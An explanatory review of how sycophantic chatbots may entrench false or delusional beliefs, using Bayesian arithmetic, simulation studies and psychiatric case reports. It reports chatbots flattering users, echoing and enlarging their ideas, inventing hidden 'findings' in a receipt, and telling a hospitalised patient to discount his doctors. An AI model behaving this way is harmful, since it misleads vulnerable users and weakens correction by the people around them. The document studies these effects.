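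If he goes to a chatbot instead, and it polishes his wording without commenting on the physics, his belief stays at 2 and its precision stays at 1. The harm is the three-point drop he missed, so he loses nothing if he would otherwise have shown the idea to nobody. The harm is also easy to undo, because the belief still falls by 3 if the friend hears about the idea a week later.

This holds only if the man infers nothing from the chatbot's failure to object. If he assumes that it would have pointed out a serious mistake, he treats the lack of an objection as evidence that there is no such mistake and updates as if the chatbot had agreed.

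Now suppose the chatbot does agree, ten times. Each reply has the value 2, and he gives each a precision of 1. The prediction error is zero every time, so the belief stays at 2, but its precision rises to 11. When the friend now says −4, the learning rate is 1/12 and the belief falls by only 0.5, to 1.5. It would take eleven such friends to bring the belief down to −1, compared with one before the replies. His opinion of his idea stays the same throughout the ten replies, so someone would have to ask how sure he is to notice a change.

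He mistakenly counts the replies as independent evidence. If the chatbot would have agreed with whatever he said, its replies contain no information about physics, and he should give them a precision of zero. A more careful user might account for all ten replies coming from one program and sharing its errors. If nine-tenths of the variance in each reply is shared, the ten replies together should get a precision of about 1.1 instead of 10, and the friend could still move the belief by about 1.9.

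Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar result with a more general model. Their chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user mistakes these for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths call the resulting update "circular". Each user grows more certain, but users as a group get no closer to the truth, even if none of them is biased towards confirming evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, likewise find that a perfectly rational simulated user can become confident in a false belief.

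The circular inference model of schizophrenia describes double counting inside the brain, so it is an inexact parallel to a chatbot echoing a user's belief. *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* distinguishes loops in which expectations contaminate the evidence from loops in which the evidence contaminates expectations. An echoing chatbot is more like the loops that start from expectations, since it returns the user's belief as if it were evidence. In the experiment, though, it was the loops that start from the evidence that were stronger in patients and were associated with more severe positive symptoms, which include delusions.

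### When certainty stops building up

The precision is 11 only if the man thinks the value of his idea is fixed. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* models learning in a changing world, where old evidence becomes less reliable with time because the thing a person is estimating may have changed. Allowing for this keeps the learning rate from falling too low.

Suppose the man is still developing his idea, so he thinks its value may change a little between replies. If this adds 0.5 to the variance of his belief each time, every echo raises the precision from 1 to 2, and the added variance lowers it back to 1 before the next reply. The friend could then move the belief by 3 after any number of echoes. If he expects less change, and the added variance is only 0.1, the friend could move it by about 1.6 after ten echoes. Someone who believes that a dead brother left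 a digital self behind probably doesn't expect the truth to change at all, so each echo would make the belief harder to move.

The protection may also wear off. In this model, people learn from experience how changeable the world is, and they lower their estimate when observations surprise them less than they expected. An echo exactly matches the man's prediction, so after a long run of echoes he should conclude that little is changing, and his certainty could then build up as before. The model was designed for other kinds of learning, so applying it to chatbots is conjecture.

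Chat logs allow only an indirect comparison. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 19 users and found that a chatbot's delusional messages influenced the user for longer than the user's influenced the chatbot. Even so, a single chatbot message lost half its influence on the user in less than one user turn. These figures describe how likely people were to write something delusional, so a belief could have been gaining precision without this measure showing it.

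### Replies that go further than the user

The man again starts with a belief of 2 and a precision of 1. If the chatbot calls his idea a breakthrough, which is worth 5 on the scale, the prediction error is +3. The belief rises to 3.5 and its precision to 2. The friend's −4 then lowers the belief by 2.5, to 1. The man still thinks his idea has some merit, whereas without the chatbot's reply he would have ended at −1.

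| Before the friend speaks | Belief | Precision | Belief after the friend's −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, or a reply with no opinion | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Ten echoing replies | 2 | 11 | 1.5 |
| One enlarging reply | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten enlarging replies, each 3 above his current belief | 8.1 | 11 | 7.1 |

Echoes alone would never have raised his belief above 2. Enlarging replies do, and they add as much precision as echoes, so repeated enlargement moves his belief further from the truth and makes it harder to correct.

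The rule doesn't limit how far a reply can move the belief. A reply worth 500 would send the belief to 251, which is absurd. A real person would presumably doubt a chatbot that made such a claim and give its reply less precision. Replies that modestly enlarge the belief are less likely to arouse suspicion, and replies that only echo it are even less likely to do so.

Praise works through reward prediction errors, which can keep the man typing but are not a term in the equation for his belief. Once he expects praise, the usual amount produces no further error, though he may keep typing out of habit. A remark such as "very few people could have seen it" is also a claim about his abilities, so if he takes it seriously, it changes what he believes about himself.

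Some cases known to Morrin and colleagues suggest that compulsive chatbot use can do harm even without a delusion. In these cases, the compulsive use did more damage than any resulting belief. The users felt that the project they were developing with the chatbot was hugely important, and they became so absorbed in it that they neglected food, sleep and other people. Morrin and colleagues compare this to mania.

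### Whether "false prediction error" is the right name

"False prediction error" describes only one of the four effects well, enlargement. The phrase already has a related use in theories of psychosis. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* applies it to error signals within the brain that carry too much weight and eventually force a person to give up sound beliefs for delusional ones. An enlarging reply also pushes the belief away from the truth, but the man in the example calculates the difference between 2 and 5 correctly, and it is the 5 that is false. If he also trusts the chatbot too much, he gives the error too much weight, which makes the two cases more alike.

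A reply that only repeats the man's belief produces no prediction error of any kind, and the certainty it adds is unjustified. A reply that doesn't point out a mistake leaves out the prediction error that a correction would have produced. Praise may produce a real reward prediction error, because the reply was more pleasant than he expected. Using one name for all three would draw attention to the chatbot's most extravagant statements and away from routine agreement, which can make a belief just as hard to correct.

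### The amplification spiral

Psychiatrists have proposed several mechanisms of their own, which divide the problem differently. Three of the more detailed proposals share an author, Hamilton Morrin of King's College London, so their agreement is not independent support.

Augustin and colleagues suggest that three chatbot behaviours combine in what people who have experienced it call an "amplification spiral". One is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. They cite an analysis of 1,319 GPT-4o conversations in which the chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards the chatbot's style more gradually. Copying a user's style doesn't indicate whether the user is right, so it doesn't fall under any of the four effects. It could still matter if people give more precision to replies that sound like them.

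The review also describes semantic leakage, in which words in a prompt influence unrelated parts of the answer. GPT-4o completed "He works as a…" with "school bus driver" when the sentence before it was "He likes yellow." A user who is already looking for hidden connections might take such an overlap for a meaningful coincidence, though nobody has shown that this happens.

Hyperpersonalised generation, the second behaviour, means producing new material from the user's own history and ideas. One man asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. The reply praised his "great eye", agreed "100%" that the receipt needed analysis, and reported supposed references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. Besides praising the man and echoing his idea, the reply enlarged his belief with these supposed findings.

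The chatbot's replies enlarged the man's belief in a way that the worked example can't represent, because the example tracks a single number that can only go up or down. He received several new beliefs about different people and organisations. Each could look like separate evidence for the same plot, even though they all came from one request.

Augustin and colleagues define sycophancy, the third behaviour, as a stance of "validation and non-challenge". Under the update rule, a chatbot that only fails to challenge a belief leaves the user as open to correction as before, while one that validates the belief makes later correction harder. To separate these two effects, an experiment would need to compare sycophantic and critical chatbots with one that gives no opinion.

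Praise has no separate role in this account. Augustin and colleagues attribute long conversations mainly to chatbots never tiring or becoming irritated. They mention a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to one. Both explanations could be right, since theirs concerns why the chatbot continues and this account concerns why the user does.

They offer the spiral as a hypothesis. Each of the three behaviours has evidence behind it, but nobody has shown that they combine to produce delusions. They also distinguish people with an existing vulnerability to psychosis from people who were previously healthy, and think that models of schizophrenia have limited relevance to the second group. Conspiracy beliefs and cults may be better comparisons for that group. The worked example fits it too, because the man's only error is to misjudge how independent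 the chatbot is.

### The comparison with shared delusions

Dohnány and colleagues liken the feedback between user and chatbot to *folie à deux*, in which two people come to share a delusion. Beasley (2026) has since built a mathematical model of the condition between two people, in *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*. When they are isolated and under strain, little reliable information reaches them from outside, so each gives more precision to what the other says. Past a tipping point, their beliefs can abruptly merge. Beasley calls this a rational response to poor information, and it involves both a lack of doubt and growing trust in the one remaining source.

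A chatbot matches this pattern only in part. In the typical human case, one partner already has a psychotic illness and passes a fixed belief to the other. Augustin and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no delusion of its own to pass on, and that the belief develops during the conversation.

Beasley's prediction about recovery may carry over better. Separating a person from their partner should work quickly if the partner has only drawn their attention away from other evidence, but recovery should be slow if the person has learned new beliefs over a long period. By analogy, taking the chatbot away would let a user hear other people's doubts again, but it would not remove the precision that the chatbot's earlier echoes had added to the belief.

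### A manic episode after psychedelics

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose ChatGPT transcript shows several of these effects together. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms at an event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept for about five hours over six nights. During that time he talked intensively with ChatGPT, which he said was for "post-psychedelic integration". He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that researchers should study it.

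Many of ChatGPT's replies enlarged what he had said. When he asked whether he was the first person to use AI after taking psilocybin, it called this "new human territory". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had changed, but added that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". This raised his opinion of himself, which was more harmful than the limited agreement, and a rater who scored the conversation only for agreement with his literal claims would have missed it. ChatGPT did object to some of his plans. It advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

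Shah and Morrin suggest reading the case as aberrant salience, with ChatGPT's grandiose replies and matching emotional tone making the man's thoughts seem more significant to him. In the update rule, this comes closest to giving his own thoughts and experiences too much precision. On this reading, the change is in the man, and the replies would be a trigger for it. The transcript records the replies but not how salient his thoughts felt, and the drugs and lack of sleep alone could have made them feel significant.

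The transcript also shows an effect that is not among the four. When the patient asked why he was in hospital, ChatGPT told him that "systems react instead of understand". Besides withholding an objection, such a reply gives the patient a reason to discount objections from everyone else. If the man in the worked example came to give his friend's opinion a precision of 0.1 instead of 1, that opinion would move the original belief by only about 0.5, roughly as little as after ten echoes. The patient refused the antipsychotic olanzapine in the emergency department, citing ChatGPT's advice, and doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act.

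On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". His sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded over two weeks. He later stopped olanzapine during a stay in a private hospital and continued to recover. He recalled that the conversation was "never-ending because the computer can always reply" and that he had become attached to it. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause than the chatbot, whose contribution they call speculative.

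### Memory, warmth and other settings

The account by Morrin and colleagues is mostly about unearned precision. They compare warmth, memory and other adjustable features of a chatbot to dials. A chatbot with a long memory, for instance, can return to a theme from an earlier session, so the user's old idea comes back and seems to have support. Fast replies encourage long sessions, while slower ones give the user time to consult someone else, which would help restore doubt.

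How much the replies vary also affects the update. Morrin and colleagues suggest that users may give predictable replies more precision because they feel dependable. But the better a user can predict a reply, the less new information it contains, so a chatbot set to be very consistent might seem more trustworthy while telling the user less.

Morrin and colleagues extend the idea with an analogy to psychiatric drugs. A warm, affirming chatbot that remembers past conversations might make self-related interpretations more convincing, somewhat as raised dopamine does. A chatbot that offers measured challenges might make beliefs more flexible, as drugs that block dopamine D2 receptors have done in some studies. They stress that the similarity is in the direction of the effect on beliefs, and they don't claim that a chatbot changes the brain as a drug does.

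If the analogy holds, an agreeable chatbot should more easily sway people with raised dopamine, including some who take medication for Parkinson's disease, and D2-blocking antipsychotics should partly protect the people who take them. But Haarsma and colleagues found that a D2 blocker reduced precision weighting in healthy volunteers, which could make unreliable testimony harder to discount.

A larger difficulty is that greater precision strengthens every reply, including a correction. Suppose warmth and memory lead the man with the physics idea to give the chatbot a precision of 4 instead of 1. One enlarging reply would take his belief from 2 to 4.4. But if the chatbot told him that the idea deserved −4, his belief would fall to −2.8, well below the −1 that his friend brought it to. The features that Morrin and colleagues worry about would then make a chatbot unusually good at correcting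 him, if he trusted it as much when it disagreed as when it agreed.

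## How much weight a person gives the chatbot

Psychologists measure how much people trust advice by asking them to estimate something, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise their own. Someone who guesses that Marilyn Monroe died in 1970, sees another person's guess of 1960 and settles on 1966 has moved 40% of the way. Researchers call this share the weight of advice, and it plays the same role as the learning rate in the update rule. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 data sets, puts the average at 39%. Under the update rule, this means people treat advice as about two-thirds as precise as their own judgement. When the adviser is equally well informed, they would do better to move halfway, because averaging two imperfect estimates tends to reduce the error.

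People usually give advice too little weight. Information about the adviser's likely quality was the strongest predictor of how much weight they gave it, while age and gender made no detectable difference. A chatbot's influence should therefore depend heavily on source reliability, which is a person's estimate of how far an informant can be trusted to be right.

### Learning whether an adviser can be trusted

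People learn source reliability partly from experience, and computational psychiatrists study this learning with an advice-taking game. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (2014), Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues had 16 pairs of men play it. In each pair, the player bet on whether blue or green would come up, and saw a pie chart of the true odds. The adviser received a tip that was right 80% of the time, then held up a blue or green card as advice. The adviser earned his larger bonus if the player's final score fell between 35 and 50, but the player needed more than 65 points to earn any bonus. The adviser therefore had a reason to help at first and a reason to mislead once the player's score reached 35. Players knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but not what the incentives were.

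In the model that best explained the players' choices, a player estimates three things:

- whether the current piece of advice is accurate
- the adviser's fidelity, meaning his present tendency to give accurate advice
- the volatility of his intentions, meaning how quickly that tendency changes

When a tip turns out to be wrong, the prediction error lowers the player's estimate of the adviser's fidelity. The drop is larger if the adviser has seemed volatile, because a bad tip may then mean that he has switched sides rather than made an honest mistake. Models without volatility, or with a fixed learning rate, explained the players' choices less well. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* adds some evidence from brain recordings of 43 healthy volunteers. Their brains processed errors about the advice before signals related to volatility, as the model predicts.

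Hauke, Wobmann and colleagues (2024) used videos of advisers from earlier games to test 18 people with a first episode of psychosis, 19 at high risk and 19 healthy volunteers in *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis*. The adviser was steadily helpful at first and then changed more often. When this happened, healthy volunteers adjusted how often they took the advice, and the other two groups adjusted less. For the at-risk group, this difference was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for medication and multiple comparisons.

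The original model fitted the healthy volunteers best. The first-episode patients fitted a version in which expected volatility drifts upwards during the game, as if the adviser seemed less predictable the longer they dealt with him. The at-risk people were split between the two versions. But the evidence for what this means is thin. The patients' higher drift and its correlation with paranoid thoughts both lost significance after correction for multiple tests. Other researchers have found similar changes in games without an adviser, so the difference may concern learning under uncertainty in general. Hauke and colleagues had also expected patients with strong delusional conviction to show unusually firm high-level beliefs, but found no sign of this.

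If the finding holds, someone in early psychosis would judge an adviser less by its record and more by the latest exchange. Months of agreement from a chatbot would then do less to secure the person's trust, and a single warning could sharply change their opinion of it.

A player in the game soon finds out whether the advice was right, and a user who asks a chatbot for computer code can find out by running it. Most worrying chatbot conversations offer no such test, including Ms. A's conversation with ChatGPT about her brother.

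### When agreement stands in for accuracy

Without feedback, a person can still judge a source by how well it agrees with what they already believe. This is often sensible, since people who are mostly right will agree with accurate sources more often than inaccurate ones. It misleads them when their belief is false or the source agrees with everybody.

Take the man with the mistaken physics idea again, and suppose he is 95% sure that it is right. He meets a new informant who, as far as he knows, is equally likely to be an expert (right 90% of the time) or a guesser (right half the time). The chance that an expert would agree with him is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. For a guesser it is 50%. Bayes' theorem then gives:

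chance of expert, if the informant agrees = 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.50) = 63%

chance of expert, if the informant disagrees = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.50) = 22%

Given his confidence, the man has reasoned correctly. But because his idea is wrong, the friend who knows physics looks to him like a guesser, and the chatbot looks like an expert. If the chatbot also agrees with him on four other matters he is equally sure of, his estimate of the chance that it is an expert rises to 94%.

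This helps with a problem in Østergaard's comparison between sycophancy and Bayesian theories of psychosis. The comparison seemed to require that a person give a source one precision when it supports their belief and another when it contradicts that belief. A person who judges the source and the claim together will arrive at two precisions even without a separate bias.

Trust built in this way would also outlast a first disagreement. Suppose the chatbot now contradicts the man on a sixth matter, and he is again 95% sure he is right. His estimate that it is an expert falls only to 81%, and his belief on that matter drops to 73%. The same objection from a stranger would have lowered it only to 89%. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports a similar effect. After participants had worked with a machine adviser that proved reliable, it gave them a recommendation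 that must have seemed implausible. The average weight they gave it fell from 0.59 to 0.50, so they still moved about halfway towards its recommendation. But that machine had earned its reputation through feedback, and a reputation built on agreement might be more fragile.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the chatbot would agree with anything. A chatbot like that agrees 100% of the time, compared with 86% for an expert, so a long unbroken run of agreement ought to make the man suspicious. Some models of these conversations include a user who suspects this.

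In experiments, agreement has had a weaker effect than the argument implies. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* describes three experiments in which people chose between an adviser who was usually accurate and one who usually agreed with them. The researchers expected people to favour the agreeing adviser when they got no feedback, but found no overall preference in either of two tasks, which had 64 and 29 participants. Some people always chose the accurate adviser, some always chose the agreeing one, and many chose each some of the time. The 31 people who got feedback chose the agreeing adviser only 17% of the time.

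Without feedback, agreement did about as well as accuracy. That would be enough for many users to take a sycophantic chatbot for a good source. Differences between people may matter more than the average, since those who always picked the agreeing adviser would presumably be most at risk.

### Counting one source many times

A user can also go wrong by treating many replies from one chatbot as if they came from separate sources. Augustin and colleagues suggest why this might be easy to do. People partly understand that algorithms choose what they see on social media, but a chatbot's conversational manner may make them less aware that it is tailoring its output to them. Asking other people may not help much, because a friend who checks the idea with the same chatbot adds little independent evidence. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) point out in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*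 that most users rely on a few systems, namely ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

The best available evidence on how people add up repeated advice comes from an experiment reported in *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* (Scheunemann, Fischer and Moritz, 2021). Participants guessed people's ages from photographs. They then saw estimates that the researchers had made up but attributed to earlier participants, and could revise their guess after each one. The analysis compared 80 people who reported many psychotic-like experiences with 1,106 who reported few.

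For one photograph, five estimates all pointed in the same direction. People with few psychotic-like experiences moved 25% of the way towards the first. If they had counted the other four as equally good and independent, they would have moved about 63% of the way to the average estimate under the update rule. They actually moved 39% of the way, and the other group moved 43%. Both groups gave the repeated advice less weight than independent estimates would deserve, even though they thought it came from different people.

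This counts against the idea that people simply add up whatever they hear. But it concerns how far their best guess moved, whereas a chatbot that echoes a person should mainly affect how sure they are. A trial with another photograph comes closer to testing that. Participants first saw three estimates that nearly matched their own and then a fourth that was 22.5% higher. Those with few psychotic-like experiences moved only 2% of the way towards the fourth estimate. They had moved 19% of the way in a trial with only one estimate, which differed less from their own.

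Near-echoes may therefore have led ordinary participants to almost ignore a later contradiction, as the model predicts. But an estimate far from three others looks like an outlier in any order, which could also explain the result. People with many psychotic-like experiences moved 18% of the way towards the odd estimate, so the earlier agreement did much less to stop them from changing their minds. If the same happened with chatbots, echoes would entrench beliefs least in some of the people clinicians worry about most. However, guessing a stranger's age matters little to anyone, and these people may respond differently when a belief is important to them.

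The same group agreed more strongly that the estimates were "just there to mislead me", yet on average they gave the latest estimate more weight. A user who says they don't trust a chatbot may still be following what it tells them.

### What makes a chatbot seem reliable

Users also judge a chatbot by how it answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested two features of replies, detail and expressed confidence, in an online experiment with 304 people in the United States. Participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100%, read an AI reply, and then rated them again. Detailed replies contained more facts, statistics and citations. Hedges such as "might" lowered a reply's expressed confidence, and words such as "clearly" raised it.

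Detailed replies with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident replies also moved people along the scale but were less likely to make them switch sides. This difference may matter for sycophancy, because an agreeing reply only has to strengthen a belief the user already holds. Participants sometimes moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it, and they did so more often when the AI expressed low confidence. Each judgement followed a single reply, so the experiment can't show how trust develops over weeks of conversation.

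Neither feature is a good guide to truth. ChatGPT's analysis of the Chinese food receipt, for example, was very detailed. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. In the update rule, such features raise the precision a person assigns to a reply without changing its actual precision. Hedging can lower the assigned precision. Wu and colleagues describe other research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to check an answer themselves, and first-person hedges reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

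Guingrich and colleagues cite evidence that the more human a chatbot seems to someone, the more social influence it has on them, and that people tend to see chatbots as unbiased experts. They also mention cases in which people were more likely to act on a chatbot's suggestion than on a human expert's, but accept that other people may still influence beliefs in general as much as chatbots do, or more.

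The evidence for fluency is less direct. Augustin and colleagues describe a study in which 16 language models picked up the style of whoever they were talking to. The study's researchers thought this probably increases trust, but that was an assumption. Nearly all current chatbots write fluently, so fluency may help explain why people trust chatbots in general, but it does little to explain why they would trust one more than another.

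### Would someone with a delusion listen to a chatbot?

People with delusions are known for ignoring what others tell them, which is a problem for any theory in which a chatbot persuades them of something. Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson (2020), in *Derationalizing Delusions*, make this resistance a main part of their account. They think researchers have focused too much on faulty reasoning. In the beads task, for instance, patients with delusions draw only 0.6 fewer beads than patients without them, and 40% to 50% show no sign of jumping to conclusions.

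Bell and colleagues point instead to how social delusions are. Most delusions concern persecution, status, love or some other relationship. People with delusions also fail to adjust their beliefs to fit those of the people around them, and as the illness worsens they seem to lose the ability to keep a belief to themselves when voicing it would harm them. Bell and colleagues suspect a fault in "coalitional cognition", the mental processes people use to form alliances, judge status and deal with groups. Miyazono and Salice similarly propose that neglecting what other people say is one of the causes of delusions. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* explains that, in their account, people neglect others' testimony by having little contact with it or by arbitrarily discounting some of it.

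*Paranoia, self-deception and overconfidence* questions whether complex social behaviour needs dedicated mental mechanisms, and the similar results from games with and without an adviser give some support to that doubt. But whatever the mechanism, patients reject what their families and doctors say about the delusion, and this remains a difficulty for chatbot theories.

One reply is that people with delusions discount only sources that disagree with them. Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012) partly tested this in *Belief Revision and Delusions*. They asked 30 patients with schizophrenia, 28 of whom had delusions, and 30 healthy people to date 35 historical events. Everyone then saw another person's answer to each question and could change their own. On average, the patients moved 54% of the way towards the advice, compared with 39% for the healthy group, although the groups were equally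 accurate and confident beforehand. Patients with more severe delusions tended to follow the advice more.

This refutes the idea that people with delusions ignore others in general. It also shows that the reply is wrong as stated, because about 98% of the advice differed from the participant's first answer, and the patients still listened to people who disagreed with them about Napoleon. They seem to resist contradiction of the delusion itself, or perhaps of any belief they hold firmly. When participants were confident of a date, the healthy group moved 9% of the way toward the advice and the patients 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant. That fits the calculation above, in which a firm belief makes anyone who contradicts it look unreliable.

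The findings are not all consistent. In *Social Inference and Beliefs Differ in Individuals With Subclinical Persecutory Delusional Tendencies*, Wellstein, Diaconescu and colleagues (2018) gave a version of the advice-taking game to 148 people with very high or very low paranoia scores. According to Scheunemann and colleagues, people with more psychotic-like experiences used less advice in this game and more often thought that the adviser was misleading them on purpose. They point out that players could not rely on their own judgement and had to choose between the adviser and a non-social cue. Suspicion may therefore reduce advice-taking mainly when deceit is a real possibility. A paranoid user might think a chatbot has no motive to deceive, or might decide that it is part of the plot, as Ms. A did when she came to believe that ChatGPT was "phishing" her.

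No known experiment has tested how people with delusions respond to someone who agrees with the delusion, and there have been few chances to observe it. *Is acting on delusions autonomous?* notes that people with delusions can hardly ever convince anyone else, so clinicians' impression that they don't listen comes almost entirely from seeing them contradicted. A chatbot can supply the agreement that used to be rare. The man who became manic after taking psilocybin refused olanzapine from his doctors and cited ChatGPT's advice. This fits the idea that he was choosing between sources rather than ignoring them all, but the support is weak because it is a single case and he had also taken several drugs.

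The objection is also weaker before a delusion has formed and for previously healthy users. Bell and colleagues themselves stress that ordinary social influence can give healthy people beliefs as strange as delusions. In one of their examples, parents adopted their son's belief that listening devices were hidden in the walls, which came from his amphetamine psychosis. In another, members of a small religious group expected God to appear on a particular cable television channel. Members of such groups have intense contact with each other and fewer ties to outsiders. A user who talks mostly to an agreeable chatbot is in a somewhat similar position, although a chatbot can't expel anyone for doubting.

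Bell and colleagues note that beliefs of this kind fade or change when the social setting does, and that mass scares usually end within weeks. If AI-associated delusions in previously healthy people work the same way, they should weaken once the person stops using the chatbot and spends time with others. A belief that survived this change would look more like an ordinary delusion, and the chatbot's past agreement would be less likely to explain why it persists.

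## Models of a conversation that drifts towards a false belief

A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just said, and what the user says next depends on that reply. A slight leaning towards a false belief can grow in this loop even if neither side intends it to. The physics example left out this feedback because it took the chatbot's replies as given. Several research groups have since modelled whole conversations, some by pure calculation, one with language models playing both parts, and one by fitting a model to real chat logs.

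### A rational user and a chatbot that aims to please

Chandra and colleagues published their model in February 2026. Their simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model's world they are safe, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views, more often the one they currently find more likely.
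2. The chatbot receives two new facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines.
3. It reports one fact to the user.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' theorem.

Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true view and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot chooses a given reply to please the user. A pleasing reply is the one that would most strengthen the view the user has just voiced, and the chatbot makes up a fact if neither real one would do this. The rest of the time, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The model gives the chatbot no preference for the false view.

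A "naive" user takes every reply to be impartial. For this user, a fact that favours the false view is 1.5 times as likely if that view is true (3/5 against 2/5), so it multiplies the odds on the false view by 1.5. A fact that favours the true view divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the user needs twelve more facts on the false side than on the true side to pass 99% confidence in it:

1.5¹² ≈ 130, so the odds are 130 to 1 and the confidence is 99.2%

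Eleven would leave the user at 98.9%, just short of 99%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reaches 99% at any point within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1.

With a fully impartial chatbot, only an unlucky run of facts can mislead the user this badly. The chance of that is at most (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, however long the conversation lasts. The rate of spirals was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and rose to 50% at π = 1. At that value, the replies contain no information about vaccines, and users become sure of one view or the other depending on what they happened to say early on.

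The model's settings also determine how much agreement it takes to sustain a false belief. Suppose the user now voices the false view every time. Pleasing replies always support it, and impartial replies support it two times in five. If more than one reply in six is pleasing, supporting replies outnumber opposing ones and the user's confidence tends to climb. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. If users instead voice each view in proportion to their confidence in it, a sycophancy rate of 60% takes roughly a third of naive users past the threshold.

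Making things up is harmful even without sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of what the user has said. If it did so in every reply, a naive user's belief would drift in no consistent direction, and by calculation the user would pass 99% confidence in the false view in about 23% of conversations. Sycophancy roughly doubles that figure, because each step towards the false view makes the user more likely to voice it and so to receive more support for it.

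The same loop also strengthens true beliefs. In the sample conversations that Chandra and colleagues plot at π = 0.8, some users quickly become sure of the truth and others become equally sure of the falsehood. Someone who starts out thinking an idea is 99% likely to be false will mostly say so, and this chatbot will mostly agree. That person would need 23 net supporting replies, instead of 12, to become more than 99% confident in the idea. The model is therefore about people who already take a false idea seriously, as Ms. A did when she asked whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself.

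### Truthful replies and suspicious users

Chandra and colleagues tested whether preventing a chatbot from making things up would stop the spirals. Their chatbot reported only true facts, but its sycophantic replies gave whichever of two facts better suited the user. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still rose with the sycophancy rate (π) and was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1.

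When the user voices the false view, this chatbot has nothing pleasing to report 36% of the time, because both facts point to the truth. The sycophancy rate therefore has to exceed five in twelve, instead of one in six, before a false belief tends to sustain itself. This higher threshold depends on there being only two facts per round, a number Chandra and colleagues chose for convenience. With ten facts, the chatbot would find at least one in favour of the false view 99% of the time. A real chatbot with access to the web has far more than ten facts to choose from, so the simulation probably understates how much a chatbot can harm a trusting user by reporting true facts selectively.

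Another remedy is to warn users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. The "informed" user in the model knows this but not how often it happens, and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, this user revises their belief about vaccines together with their estimate of how often the chatbot is sycophantic.

A user who suspects sycophancy is much harder to mislead. When the informed user first voices the false view and the chatbot agrees, the user's odds on that view rise by a factor of only 1.14, because a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed anyway. If the chatbot disagrees, the odds fall by the full factor of 1.5, since only an impartial reply would contradict the user. Ten agreeing replies in a row would take a naive user from 50% to 98%, but the informed user only to 60%. Further agreement would not raise that figure, because the informed user would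 have concluded that the chatbot agrees with everything. The informed user therefore gives more weight to disagreement than to agreement, which is the opposite of the bias towards confirming evidence in Østergaard's comparison.

Some informed users still spiralled. The rate was significantly above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then fell at higher values. To become nearly certain of the false view, an informed user needs some replies that look honest, such as a fact supporting that view just after the user has voiced the true one. A moderately sycophantic chatbot gives a few such replies by chance, but a very sycophantic one hardly ever does, so in this model the moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous to informed users.

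Chandra and colleagues also combined the two remedies, a truthful chatbot and an informed user. Spirals were again rarer than with a naive user, but they were significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more than the one that makes things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth leaves fainter statistical traces. Another reason is that a true fact in favour of the false view, even a cherry-picked one, would be easier to find if that view were correct. It should therefore raise the odds of that view by a factor of about 1.3, even for a user who knows that the chatbot is trying to please.

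### Does the model set a limit on human robustness?

Real people may be less prone to spiral than the ideal reasoner in the model. That reasoner is ideal only in drawing the right conclusions from their starting assumptions, and the naive user's main assumption, that the chatbot is impartial, is false. Someone who ignored chatbots completely would never spiral, although they would also learn nothing from an honest one. Most people who start with a firm and correct opinion would also avoid spiralling.

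Ville's inequality limits how often an informed user can become confident in the false view. The user's odds on that view start at 1 and measure how well it has predicted the chatbot's replies compared with the true view. If the user's picture of the chatbot is correct, these odds stay the same on average from one round to the next. They can't fall below zero, so they can reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99. If they reached it more often, their average would rise above 1.

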